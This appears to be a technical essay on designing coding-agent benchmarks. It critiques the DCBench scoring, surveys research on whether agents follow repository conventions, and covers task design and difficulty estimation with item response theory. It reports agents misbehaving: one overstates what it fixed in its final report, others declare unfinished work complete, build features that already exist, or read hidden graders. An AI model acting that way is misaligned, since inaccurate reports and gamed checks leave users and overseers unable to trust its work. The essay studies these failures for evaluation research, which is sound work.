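| Audit log | 3 | `withAuditLog` in the added lines | 0: no audit record | 2: unapproved event name in one run |
| Date picker | 2 | `DateRangePicker`, with no import of `CalendarRange` | 2 | 2 |
| Button style | 1 | The `secondary` style | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | | 3 | 5 |

The baseline built a working export in 16 turns for $0.47. It never encountered the date-picker trap, because the dashboard already used `DateRangePicker` and the deprecated component was on another page. A trap only tests an agent that has a reason to look at it, so leftover code belongs near the feature the agent has to change.

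With Brief, the agent's preliminary searches returned the audit rule and the reason for it, the date-picker rule, and a customer's request for exports by date range. Brief turned these results into a specification before coding began, and the agent wrapped the export in `withAuditLog`.

The score of 5 doesn't fit the scoring method. Dillon and Varanasi describe the checks as pass or fail, but the audit rule received partial credit. They also say every score is an average of three runs, and only one run lost a point, so the average should be about 5.7. The notification-settings task similarly scored 3 out of 4, although both of its checks are marked as passes. These errors are too small to change the overall result, but they suggest nobody recalculated the totals from the individual checks.

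### What the result supports

DCBench has eight tasks, and Dillon and Varanasi ran each one three times in each setup, for 48 runs. The baseline earned 19 of the 41 points (46%), and the version with Brief earned 39 (95%). A reviewer who didn't know which setup had produced each change judged two of the baseline's eight results and all eight of those made with Brief ready to merge.

Dillon and Varanasi attribute the gap mainly to access to information. They say the baseline followed every decision visible in the code and failed on those that required outside knowledge. Their own results contradict the claim about visible decisions. With the middleware rule counted once, the baseline passed 7 of 10 checks on visible decisions, 2 of 6 on partly visible ones and neither of the 2 on invisible ones. Their figure of 100% for visible decisions leaves out three rules they mark as visible: cursor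 pagination, test location and the use of Drizzle.

The baseline lost 5 points on visible decisions, 12 on partly visible ones and 5 on invisible ones. More than three-quarters of the 22 points lost were therefore for rules that left some trace in the code. The main difficulty was that an agent could find the right function without knowing that the team required it.

Even the labels are uncertain, because a rule's visibility depends partly on the task. The baseline missed `withAuditLog` in the CSV export but used it correctly when building a page for viewing the audit log. It also followed the `withAuth` rule when adding rate limits. Brief's summary says code comments document that rule in the rate-limiting task, but another part of the same page says the requirement is not in the code.

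Five points depend on one possibly faulty task, which was to add pagination to the list of users. The baseline agent read the code, reported that the route already had full cursor pagination, and stopped after four turns without changing anything. Dillon and Varanasi conclude that it mistook the existing helper functions for a finished feature. They may be right, but the agent's report could also be true. Someone could settle this by requesting the list from the unmodified application and checking whether it returns every user at once. Without this task, the baseline's score would be 19 of 36, or 53%.

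The two setups differed in their time limits as well as their access to stored decisions. The baseline had 5 minutes per task and the version with Brief had 30. Baseline runs averaged about 5.1 minutes, even though the pagination run ended early, so many probably ran out of time. This might explain why the baseline never wrote tests. Runs with Brief averaged about 15 minutes. Dillon and Varanasi say that Claude Opus 4.6 did the planning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the coding in both setups, but they also describe the baseline as having no planning step.

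Brief also retrieved the same decisions the grader scored. During the bulk-delete task, it gave the agent the rule to use `withAuditLog` instead of `createAuditEntry`. During the search task, it confirmed that `withAuth` was required. An agent that has the scoring criteria should score well, so for the two invisible rules, the comparison shows only that an agent can follow a rule it has been given and is unlikely to guess it otherwise.

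The human review is weaker evidence for the automatic scores than it seems. The reviewer's scores were within 5% of the automatic ones, but the reviewer used the same pass and fail criteria, so the agreement doesn't show that the criteria were good. The reviewer could probably also guess which changes came from Brief, because those were longer and always included tests.

Dillon and Varanasi acknowledge many of these problems. They describe the work as a proof of concept and say they designed the decisions to produce a measurable gap. They call the evaluation partly circular and note that it covers one repository and one family of models. They consider the lack of a stronger baseline the most important limitation, and propose three baselines: a specification without stored decisions, stored decisions without a specification, and acceptance criteria written by hand.

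The second of these would be easy to run, since the 15 decisions would fit in a short text file. Some evidence suggests that such a file could help a lot. Next.js publishes tests of coding agents, and in April 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 43% of them without help and 75% when the repository included the framework's documentation. However, a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, and the tests cover a public framework rather than a company's private rules. Several newer agents pass all of the tests without the documentation, so DCBench's baseline is also out of date.

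### How much a stated rule helps

Benchmarks that use rules from real projects show much smaller gains than DCBench. Dang and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. When they gave the agent a link to the project's rules and told it to read them, compliance was about 57%. It rose to about 66% when they put the extracted rules in a file in the agent's environment.

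The starting point was low partly because agents usually didn't try to open the rules. With only the link, they tried in 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, such as a harness cutting off long output, so a builder who calls a rule discoverable should check that the harness lets the agent read it. But access was only part of the problem, because agents opened the local file in 91.6% of runs and still broke about a third of the rules.

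In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents rules extracted automatically from six Python projects, and overall compliance rose by 5 to 7 percentage points across three models. Without this help, the agents followed 88–96% of the rules about how the software should behave, but only 25–34% of the rules about tests, documentation, changelogs and style. In one example, an agent added an option to Jinja, a library for generating web pages, and passed all 171 functional checks but omitted the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires.

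*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 303 repair tasks around rules drawn from maintainers' code review comments. Even when the agents had the rule in writing, 221 of their 644 working repairs broke it. Giving GPT-5.5 the rule raised its compliance among working repairs from 54.6% to 70.5%. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) reports a similar result for *SWE-Shield*, another benchmark based on code review, where agents still broke more than 30% of the design rules after receiving guidance specific to the issue.

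Agents may be especially weak at logging. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) reports that they failed to follow explicit logging instructions 67% of the time. Only 1.3% of the pull requests studied had such instructions, so the figure comes from a small number of cases.

DCBench's jump from 46% to 95% therefore looks unusual. It may reflect the longer time limit, the detailed specifications and the answers that Brief gave during the work. The rules were also easier to satisfy, since most required only one named function or component, and no task tested more than three rules. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, more than 20 rules applied in an average run.

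Extra rules can also make it harder for an agent to complete the main task. When He, Wang and colleagues supplied the review rule, the share of tasks with a working repair fell by 0.7 to 9.9 points, depending on the model. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding architectural rules to a fixed specification lowered performance by an average of 30 points. On the SWE-bench Verified tasks, by contrast, supplying the rules hardly changed the share of tasks solved. How much a rule lowers performance probably depends on whether it affects the design of the solution or only its presentation. Benchmarks should report functional success as well as compliance, because compliance scores alone would not show this drop.

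### Planting a convention fairly

A convention belongs in a benchmark if a competent newcomer could learn it, understand why it exists and satisfy it in any reasonable way. DCBench's audit-logging rule can be rebuilt to meet this standard.

1. **Write down the rule, its scope and its reason.** "Use `withAuditLog`" names a function without explaining what the team needs from it. A better version is: "Every data export and bulk deletion must leave an audit record with the user, the action and the number of rows, because auditors check these records each quarter." This would have settled whether the rule covered the bulk-delete task. Contribution guides and code reviews are good sources, because somebody has already needed the rules they contain.

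2. **Give the agent a way to learn it.** The request can state the rule, or the repository can contain it in a guide, in a comment or in consistent use across similar code. For audit logging, a note above `createAuditEntry` could say that it is for internal events such as logins and must not be used for exports. The builder can then ask an engineer who hasn't seen the rule to find it in the repository. If the engineer can't, the request should state the rule or the builder should drop it. Stored decisions from outside the repository are a fair test only if every agent in the comparison can consult them.

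3. **Record visibility separately for each task.** He, Zhang and colleagues label every pairing of a task and a rule according to whether the request states the rule. The label for a rule that agents must find in the repository should also say where they can find it. A reader can then tell an agent that ignored an instruction from one that didn't search.

4. **Give the wrong option a reason to exist.** Real projects keep old functions because something still depends on them. If `createAuditEntry` has legitimate uses elsewhere in Prism Analytics, choosing between the two functions requires judgement. He, Wang and colleagues reject tasks that contain helper functions invented only to make a rule testable.

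5. **Make sure the task needs the rule.** The builder should be able to point to the part of the request that brings the rule into play. The dark-mode task fails this test, because an agent can meet the request without any new application settings. If only some solutions bring the rule into play, the grader needs a "not applicable" result for the others.

6. **Test the effect.** The hidden test should run an export and then look in the audit log for one record with the right user, action and row count. An agent that writes the record through its own function passes, and one that only mentions `withAuditLog` in a comment fails. A task from He, Wang and colleagues works this way. The agent has to make a data export raise an error for unsupported types of data, and the rule is that the message must name the type. The test exports a column of complex numbers and looks for "complex128" in the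 message.

Some rules are about the code itself, such as a ban on a deprecated component. For those, the checker should parse the program and inspect what it imports and uses, because a text search also matches comments. If a rule depends on taste, a scoring rubric may suit it better than a test.

7. **Try the checker on known solutions.** The builder needs at least one solution that follows the rule in the expected way, one that follows it by another route, and one that works but breaks the rule. The untouched repository should also fail the task. He, Zhang and colleagues tested their checks on 114 compliant changes and 341 that broke a specific rule. The checks accepted all the compliant changes and caught 302 of the violations. All 39 misses were misleading documentation, because the checks could tell that an agent had edited a document but not whether the text was true.

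8. **Run the same agent with and without the rule in the request.** The model, harness, time limit and planning steps should stay the same. If the agent complies only when the request states the rule, it can follow the convention but didn't find it or didn't realise that it was compulsory. If it fails both times, either the agent can't apply the rule or the checker is wrong, and reading a few of the failed attempts should show which.

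## Writing the request and choosing which decisions a task tests

A convention affects a benchmark's score only if some task depends on it, so the builder also has to plan the tasks as a set. Tasks differ in the kind of work they involve, the judgement they require and how much information the request gives. If nearly all the tasks are alike in one of these respects, the average score is weak evidence of how an agent would perform on tasks that differ in that respect.

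### Kinds of work

In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count only about 18–22% of SWE-bench's tasks as feature requests. Developers often build a feature over several pull requests, so a method that turns single pull requests into tasks tends to miss such features. FeatureBench instead builds tasks from a project's tests. Software traces which functions a test file uses and removes those that the project's other sampled tests don't need. The agent must then write the missing code. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the tasks on SWE-bench and 11.0% of the 200 on FeatureBench. FeatureBench's tasks are also larger, so the kind of work doesn't explain the whole gap. Each is missing more than 100 lines of code, while the median SWE-bench fix changes about 15.

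Snorkel AI, another company that sells expert-made data, produced *Senior SWE-Bench*, which has 100 tasks, 50 of them public. The benchmark groups tasks by what the agent mainly has to do. In an "investigate" task, the agent starts from a symptom and has to find the cause, often by running the software. In a "design" task, it has to build something and choose how. The public set has 25 tasks of each type. The investigate tasks cover 20 bugs and 5 performance problems, and the design tasks cover 24 features and 1 migration (a move from an old system or format to a new one).

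Performance work needs its own category because a change can leave the program working without making it faster. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 intended speed-ups that coding agents had written and maintainers had merged. Nine gave no significant gain or made performance worse, and 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. A performance task therefore has to measure speed before and after the change and check that the program still behaves the same way.

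Some engineering work isn't meant to change a program's behaviour at all. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, in *SWE Atlas*, present 284 tasks of this sort from Scale AI, in three groups:

- **Questions about code (124 tasks).** One asks how Grafana, a monitoring tool, decides what to do next when its alert checks fall behind and a data source stops responding. The agent has to run the software and support its answer with what it observed.
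- **Test writing (90 tasks).** The agent writes tests for code that already works. The grader runs them, replaces the tested code with an empty stand-in and runs them again. Useful tests pass the first time and fail the second.
- **Refactoring (70 tasks).** The agent improves the structure of the code without changing what it does, for example by moving shared functions into a separate package.

Ordinary tests measure refactoring poorly because they mostly check that nothing broke. Every model that Raghavendra and colleagues compared would have passed 60–80% of the refactoring tasks if judged by tests alone. Pass rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower on the required structural criteria, such as removing the old definitions.

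Structure also matters when the request is for new behaviour. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues describe NITR, a set of 21 small C++ cases. Each has a natural request, a maintainable way to meet it and a tempting shortcut. The grader checks both the behaviour and the structure of the code. Across 23 combinations of model and tools, about 175 of the 483 results passed both kinds of check, and 64 worked but were badly structured. Tests of behaviour alone would therefore have accepted about 239 results, more than a quarter of them badly structured. Pass rates averaged 53.5% on the short cases and 20.6% on those with several steps. This could be because early shortcuts make later changes harder, but longer cases also give an agent more chances to fail.

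### The judgement that sudo L7 tests

sudo L7, the benchmark that Surge AI built largely on licensed production code, is about decisions that surround the coding. "L7" is a common label for staff engineers, who often receive vague requests and have to work out what needs doing. Heiner and colleagues give "Make this faster" as an example. The correct response to a task may be a code change, a review, a rollout plan or an explanation of why the obvious change would cause a bigger problem.

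Heiner and colleagues label 23 requests as conversational, 17 as terse instructions, 6 as bug reports with evidence, 5 as questions, 5 as messages relayed from customer support and 2 as formal tickets. In ten tasks, the request contains a false premise. For example, a user might ask for a faster database query when the delay is in the network. The agent has to check the premise and tell the user that it is wrong.

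Each task's author began with a decision that a leading model had got wrong, then built a request around it and wrote a hidden rubric. The 60 rubrics contain 1,287 criteria, each labelled with one or more of eight dimensions of engineering behaviour. Of these, 374 are *gating*, meaning that an attempt fails if it misses any one of them.

| Dimension | What the grader looks for | Gating criteria | Tasks with at least one |
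|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The requested change works | 171 | 48 |
| Truthful reporting | The agent claims only what it did and checked | 66 | 48 |
| Verification | The agent tested its work, including unusual cases | 58 | 37 |
| Engineering craft | The design is secure, maintainable and suits the system | 53 | 29 |
| Thought partnership | The agent questions bad assumptions and points out risks | 51 | 32 |
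| Communication | The user can follow the decisions and remaining limits | 35 | 24 |
| Persistence | The agent recovers from setbacks and seeks clarification when needed | 22 | 16 |
| Practical judgement | The agent reuses what exists and avoids needless complexity | 14 | 7 |

More than half of the gating criteria (203) are not labelled as testing functional correctness, so an agent can write working code and still fail. In one task, the user wants trustworthy fraud labels in a dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because it opened its report by claiming to have fixed the labelling when known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added and what it couldn't repair without the actual data.

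The table also shows that poor practical judgement can cause an attempt to fail in only 7 of the 60 tasks, so an agent that often builds more than it should could still score well overall.

### Hazards and restraint

One sudo L7 task asks the agent to correct a typo in a variable in Terraform, a tool that creates servers and network equipment from written descriptions. The fix takes one line, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads incoming traffic across servers. The rubric requires the agent to notice this and warn the user before anyone deploys the change. Heiner and colleagues call this a *hazard* case because an agent can do exactly what the user asked and still leave them exposed to a serious problem.

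In a *restraint* case, the right response is to do only what is needed. A user of a charitable-giving app asked whether donors could split a donation between organisations. Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and its 267 tests all passed. But the app already had this feature, and Opus had seen the relevant code while working. The project would have two systems for the same job. Under the rubric, a response earns credit for pointing out the existing feature and asking what else the user needs.

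A benchmark needs both tasks with hazards and tasks with sound requests. An agent that attaches warnings to every change would do well if every task had a hazard, and one that never questions a request would do well if every request were sound. Heiner and colleagues don't say how many of their tasks are of each kind, so readers can't check the balance.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that these habits trade off. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developers' fix before the agent started, so the right response to the bug report was to leave the code alone. The five models they tested made needless changes in 35–65% of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation.

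Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to stop if it was already fixed, made it leave the code alone more often, both when that was right and when it was wrong. When the bug was already fixed, the model correctly changed nothing in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. Gloaguen and colleagues also tried the instruction on 150 bugs that a weaker model had tried and failed to fix, and the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini wrongly changed nothing rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. The instruction made no clear difference on ordinary, untouched bugs, so the standard benchmark would have revealed neither effect.

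### Starting from someone else's work

Most benchmarks give the agent code that nobody has yet changed for the task, but in practice an agent may take over a half-fixed bug from a colleague or another agent. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 198 examples of work that an agent had declared complete although hidden tests still failed. The examples come from DeepSWE, which has tasks written for real repositories, and Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks. The next agent receives the original request and the altered files, with no sign that an earlier attempt failed.

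The remaining work is often small. The median DeepSWE starting point already passes 98.4% of its hidden tests. Yet five models solved 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points fewer DeepSWE tasks from these starting points than from clean code. The ranking of the models also reversed. In most failed runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the same model could pass most of them when it started from clean code.

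Li and colleagues call this *acceptance bias*. The agent uses the existing work to judge what remains, without comparing it with the request. In one case, an agent looked over the changes, ran the project's tests and submitted without editing a file. A person taking over a task would usually hear that someone had already worked on it, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary handovers. A benchmark builder could test this by adding one sentence about the earlier attempt to half of the requests.

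### Putting the tasks on a grid

A builder can plan for this variety with a grid that has kinds of work down the side and kinds of decision across the top. This example is for a web application:

| Kind of work | Carry out a sound request | Notice a hazard | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Find and repair a crash | The obvious repair deletes saved data | Someone has already fixed the bug |
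| Feature | Add a data export | The export would include other customers' records | The feature already exists |
| Migration | Move passwords to a safer format | Users can't log in during the change | Only one of the two tables needs to move |
| Refactoring | Merge two duplicate functions | Outside programs call one of them by name | The functions look alike but differ for a reason |
| Performance | Speed up a slow page | Storing results would show one user another's data | The page is already fast and the user's connection is slow |
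| Code review | Find the fault in a change | The change is safe only if another goes first | The change is sound and needs no revision |

Four tasks in each of the 18 cells would make a set of 72. The tasks in sudo L7 are less evenly spread, with 53 of the 60 on features or debugging and seven on all other kinds of work. If a builder can't find the same number of realistic tasks for every cell, averaging scores within each cell before averaging across cells keeps the cells with the most tasks from dominating the result.

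An even grid doesn't match the mix of work at any real company, where bug fixes may far outnumber migrations. But a company can weight the rows to match its own work if the builder publishes results for each row and each row has enough tasks. Senior SWE-Bench has only five public performance tasks. Agents solved one in 89% of attempts, another in 11%, and the other three never, so the category's 20% average depends almost entirely on one task.

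Mined tasks usually leave the last column empty. The SWE-bench recipe requires at least one test that fails on the old code, so every task needs an edit, and an agent that always edits something isn't penalized for it. Applying the reference solution in advance, as Gloaguen and colleagues did, easily turns existing bug fixes into tasks that need no change. Hazards take more work, because the author has to know what could go wrong in that system.

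### How much to put in the request

A request can specify most of the solution or almost none of it. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same 100 refactorings in two forms. The detailed descriptions averaged 1,921 characters, while the short ones averaged 38 and named only an area to improve. Each result was scored on how well it kept the tests passing and matched the refactoring that human developers had chosen. The best score was 69.6% with the detailed descriptions and less than 8% with the short ones.

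This result is hard to interpret because an agent given a 38-character request may have overlooked the problem or found a different, equally good way to tidy the code. Thillen and colleagues removed checks that seemed to demand arbitrary choices, but the score still depends on what one group of developers chose. When agents proposed several plans and the researchers selected the one closest to the developers' choice, the best score rose to 20.6%. Choosing among plausible plans therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

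Zhou and colleagues argue for complete requests. Each FeatureBench request gives the new function's name, location, inputs, outputs and expected behaviour, so agents don't have to guess what the hidden tests will call. Wu (2026), in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, warns that a benchmark can be hard only because it hides arbitrary details. Agents then fail because they guessed wrong, so a low score doesn't measure their skill.

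In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Gabor argues for leaving some rules out of a task's instructions. He asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git. The result passed his first tests, but it let users record and alter files outside the repository, which is a security risk. The instructions hadn't forbidden this, so a test for it would normally count as overly strict. Adding the rule to the instructions would make the test fair, but if benchmark builders add every such rule, the task becomes an exercise in following instructions. When Gabor added the test and left the rule out, a stronger model, GPT-5.2-codex, made the same mistake in 75% of a small number of runs.

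A reader replied that a sensible developer might leave this protection out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. That is a fair objection to Gabor's task, but a builder can answer it by stating in the request that the program will handle files from strangers. The protection would then be necessary, and the agent would still have to think of it.

Another reason to include some incomplete requests is that real requests are often incomplete. Epoch AI notes that CursorBench takes its tasks from real sessions in Cursor, an AI code editor, and that the tasks are ambiguous by design.

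Length is a poor guide to whether a request is fair. Snorkel AI contrasts a 549-character request from Senior SWE-Bench with a 5,888-character one from SWE-Bench Pro. The short one reports that a backlog of database changes keeps growing until someone restarts the service. It describes when the problem begins and names no file or function, but it does require that the service must not confirm that it has saved data until the end of a complete transaction. The long request names several functions and specifies what one of them should do with a second colon in a publisher's details. A request needs this kind of detail when the tests depend on those functions, but it can be much shorter when the tests check only what the software does.

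The builder has to define the desired result precisely enough to measure, without dictating how to reach it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how coding benchmarks differ from real work with agents, calls this the hardest open problem in its proposed approach to evaluation. One way to make progress is to extend the visibility labels for conventions to everything the grader checks.

| Where an engineer could learn the requirement | Example | What the grader can fairly expect |
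|---|---|---|
| In the request | When to confirm that data is saved | Full compliance |
| In the repository or the running system | The donation feature that already exists | The agent finds it and takes it into account |
| From general professional knowledge | A Git-like program shouldn't alter files outside its repository | A safe result, if the request makes the purpose clear |
| Nowhere | The exact wording of scikit-learn's deprecation warning | Nothing, unless the agent can ask |

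*RepoMAS* (2026) classifies the requirements in its own test set in a similar way, labeling each as stated, following from the request or common knowledge, or discovered only during the work. A builder can use such labels to report how often agents meet each kind of requirement. Agents seem to have plenty of room to improve on the requirements they must discover. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated everyday requests, which mainly required finding unstated constraints by exploring the surroundings. The best model passed 48.3%. These were not coding tasks, so the figure may not apply to coding agents.

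General professional knowledge causes the most disputes, because engineers disagree about what is obvious. If more than half of the tested models usually miss a requirement that is implied but never stated, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the omission to the request and doesn't count it against the agent. Otherwise, it treats the requirement as one that a reader could infer.

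This rule is easy to apply and consistent, but it works badly for hazards. If most models overlook the same hazard, such as what a Terraform change will do on deployment, none of them loses credit for it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a missed requirement isn't necessarily an ambiguous one. As with planted conventions, engineers who haven't seen the answer are better judges. The builder can ask them what they would check before shipping the change. If none of them mentions the hazard, the request needs another clue.

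Requirements that appear nowhere are fair only if the agent can ask about them. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent receives an incomplete request for new software and can question a simulated client, a second model that has the full list of requirements. The tests use the same list, so the task stays fixed however the conversation goes. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from existing tasks, including some from SWE-Bench Pro, and gives the agent a tool for asking the user, but the agent has to decide whether it needs to ask. In sudo L7, an agent can ask a question only in the final report that ends its attempt, so it gets no answer during the attempt. That is enough for the donation task, where a question is the right result, but the benchmark can't show whether an agent would make good use of the answer.

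## Selecting tasks across difficulty

Benchmark builders need to consider how hard tasks are as well as what kinds of work and decisions they involve, because a task that every agent solves, or that every agent fails, doesn't help compare them. Builders usually estimate difficulty from the time a person would need, the size of the reference solution, and how often existing models succeed.

### Human time

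The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who already knew the codebase. Brand and Denain report that the estimates were under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 52%, one to four hours for 8%, and more than four hours for only three tasks.

Estimates like these are easy to collect, don't depend on any model, and correlate with which tasks agents solve. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the results of the ten best systems on the public leaderboard. Of the 285 tasks that all ten systems solved, 49% had an estimate under 15 minutes. Of the 51 that none solved, 14% had an estimate under 15 minutes and 33% had one above an hour.

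Individual estimates can still be far off. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, timed engineers on four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks. The tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The engineers may not have known the projects, which would have slowed them down.

Measured times are more reliable than estimates but take longer to collect. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. Even so, 21 of the 169 tasks have only a researcher's estimate. Human time proved a good scale of difficulty, explaining 83% of the variation in models' success rates.

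Some tasks are easy for people but hard for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer use, 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take under 30 minutes. Many of the short tasks depend on seeing and operating a screen. Coding agents work mostly with text, so the mismatch is probably smaller for them. Other tasks are tedious for a person but quick for an agent, such as renaming a function in 200 files.

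### Size of the reference solution

A script can count the lines that a reference solution changes. In SWE-bench Verified, this count rises with the time estimates, from an average of 5 lines in the group with the shortest estimates to 14 and then 50 in the next two. Deng and colleagues used size to make SWE-Bench Pro harder. They noted that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines, and they excluded changes that small. The reference solutions in SWE-Bench Pro average 107 lines across four files. At release, the best model solved less than a quarter of the public tasks, while top scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. Size doesn't explain all of that gap, because the projects and languages also differ and many of the tasks later proved to be broken.

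Where a task's code changes are may affect its difficulty as much as how many there are. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 tasks that an agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted about five times each. They trained a statistical model to predict whether the agent would succeed at least once. Given one solved and one unsolved task, it picked out the solved one 86% of the time. The strongest predictors were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate places edited, and the distance between those places. Tasks in large repositories with many folders were also harder. The wording of the request added almost nothing to the predictions overall, though it mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty.

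Part of that accuracy may come from recognising repositories. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so tasks from the same repository could appear in both the training and test data.

The size of a change also doesn't show how hard the fix was to find. An engineer can spend two days finding a race condition and fix it in one line. The Terraform typo in sudo L7 needs a one-line change too, and the hard part is noticing what its deployment could do. A large change may be one simple edit repeated many times.

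### Solve rates of existing models

The most direct way to estimate a task's difficulty is to run some models on it. In Al-Haque and Johnson's study, the agent solved 49.8% of tasks in every run, 32.5% in none, and 17.7% in only some. Repeated runs make it less likely that a task is judged too hard because of one unlucky failure. An agent that solves a task half the time has a 50% chance of failing a single run, but only a 3% chance of failing five in a row.

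Solve rates depend on the models and harness used to measure them, so they go out of date as soon as stronger models appear. They also don't show whether a failure was due to a hard problem, a faulty test or a tight time limit. Measuring them also costs money. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) puts the cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500.

Ge and colleagues tried to predict difficulty without running anything, using the request, the reference solution, the tests and the repository. For new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, their predictions ranked a success above a failure 84% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that used only each agent's average. For SWE-Bench Pro, after training on other benchmarks, their best result was 70%, compared with 57% for the baseline. That is accurate enough for a first sort of draft tasks but not for the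 final selection.

Benchmark builders learn most from tasks where the time estimates and the agents' results disagree. Of the 51 tasks that none of the ten leading systems solved, about seven were estimated to take under 15 minutes. Either agents have a specific weakness on these tasks or the tasks are flawed, so they are the ones to examine first.

### Item response theory

A solve rate mixes up the difficulty of the task with the ability of the models that attempted it. *Item response theory* (IRT), which exam designers use for tests such as the SAT, estimates the two separately from a table of who solved what. In its two-parameter form, the probability that an agent solves a task is

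P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of solving the task. The parameter a is the task's *discrimination*, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Ge and colleagues use a simpler version in which every task has the same discrimination.

Suppose that one agent has an ability of 0.5 and another has 1.5. Three invented tasks would give these results:

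| Task | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Weaker agent succeeds | Stronger agent succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched to both agents | 2 | 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Too easy | 2 | −2 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.6 points |
| Mostly luck | 0.2 | 1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5 points |

The easy task would be useful for comparing much weaker agents. The task that depends on luck is of little use for comparing agents of any ability. For example, its hidden tests might require a function name that agents can only guess.

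Odd response patterns can help a builder find faulty tasks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 81% of the items its method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The benchmarks it audited use fixed answer labels, so the method may work less well on tasks with many correct solutions.

IRT also measures how much a task contributes to an estimate of ability. In the simpler version, a task's information is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so one task the agent solves half the time provides about as much information as 25 tasks it solves 99% of the time.

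A task's discrimination depends on which systems are in the data. Liu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to 134 leaderboard submissions from 2023 to 2025. Only 164 of the 500 tasks separated the top ten systems, because all ten solved 285 tasks and all ten failed another 51. The other 336 tasks still had a higher average discrimination than those 164, 2.52 against 1.82, because they distinguish a weak system of 2023 from a strong one of 2025 very well. A builder who wants to compare current models should fit IRT to results from models of similar strength.

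These forms of IRT give each agent a single ability, which suits some benchmarks better than others. For a typical pair of leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, the higher-scoring one solved 93.5% of the tasks that the other solved, compared with about 77% expected from their scores alone. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, a single ability would hide large differences between the top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 of the 100 tasks, and each led on some of those 14.

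### Valid and invalid difficulty

A task can have an ideal solve rate and still be difficult for the wrong reason. Vrdoljak and colleagues required difficulty to come from reasoning, never from withheld information. Their instructions to authors listed four valid and four invalid sources of difficulty. In the table, the SymPy and pylint cases come from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, and the other examples are illustrative.

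| Source of difficulty | Valid? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining knowledge from several modules | Yes | An export must respect the permission rules, the database layout and the audit log |
| A real trade-off | Yes | A report must load faster without showing out-of-date figures |
| An unwritten convention that the agent can discover | Yes | Every existing list uses cursor pagination, though no guide requires it |
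| Chained work | Yes | The choice of a storage format affects how hard a later migration will be |
| A fact that appears nowhere in the repository | No | In SymPy, the request describes one bug, but the tests also check fixes for two others |
| A single acceptable implementation that the request doesn't signal | No | In pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions |
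| One file that gives the whole answer away | No | A leftover design note contains the finished algorithm |
| A grader or reference solution that the agent can read | No | The agent opens the hidden tests and writes code for their exact inputs |

A task is unfairly hard if its description leaves out necessary facts or its tests require a specific implementation that the description never mentions. It is easier than its author intended if the agent can read the grader or find a file that gives away the solution. In either case, the solve rate no longer measures the skill the author wanted to test.

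Vrdoljak and colleagues also encouraged authors to combine two kinds of work, such as a migration that must remain compatible with older versions. They found that a task with only one kind was usually too easy.

### Choosing tasks because models fail them

Toptal chose the final 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE for their difficulty against current frontier models. While building a task, its author had to run Claude Opus 5 on it five times. If every run scored zero, someone had to check the task, because a broken grader would also give all zeros. These trial runs stopped after 100 steps, while the final evaluation allowed 1,000 and Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 160. Some tasks may therefore have looked harder in the trial than they were.

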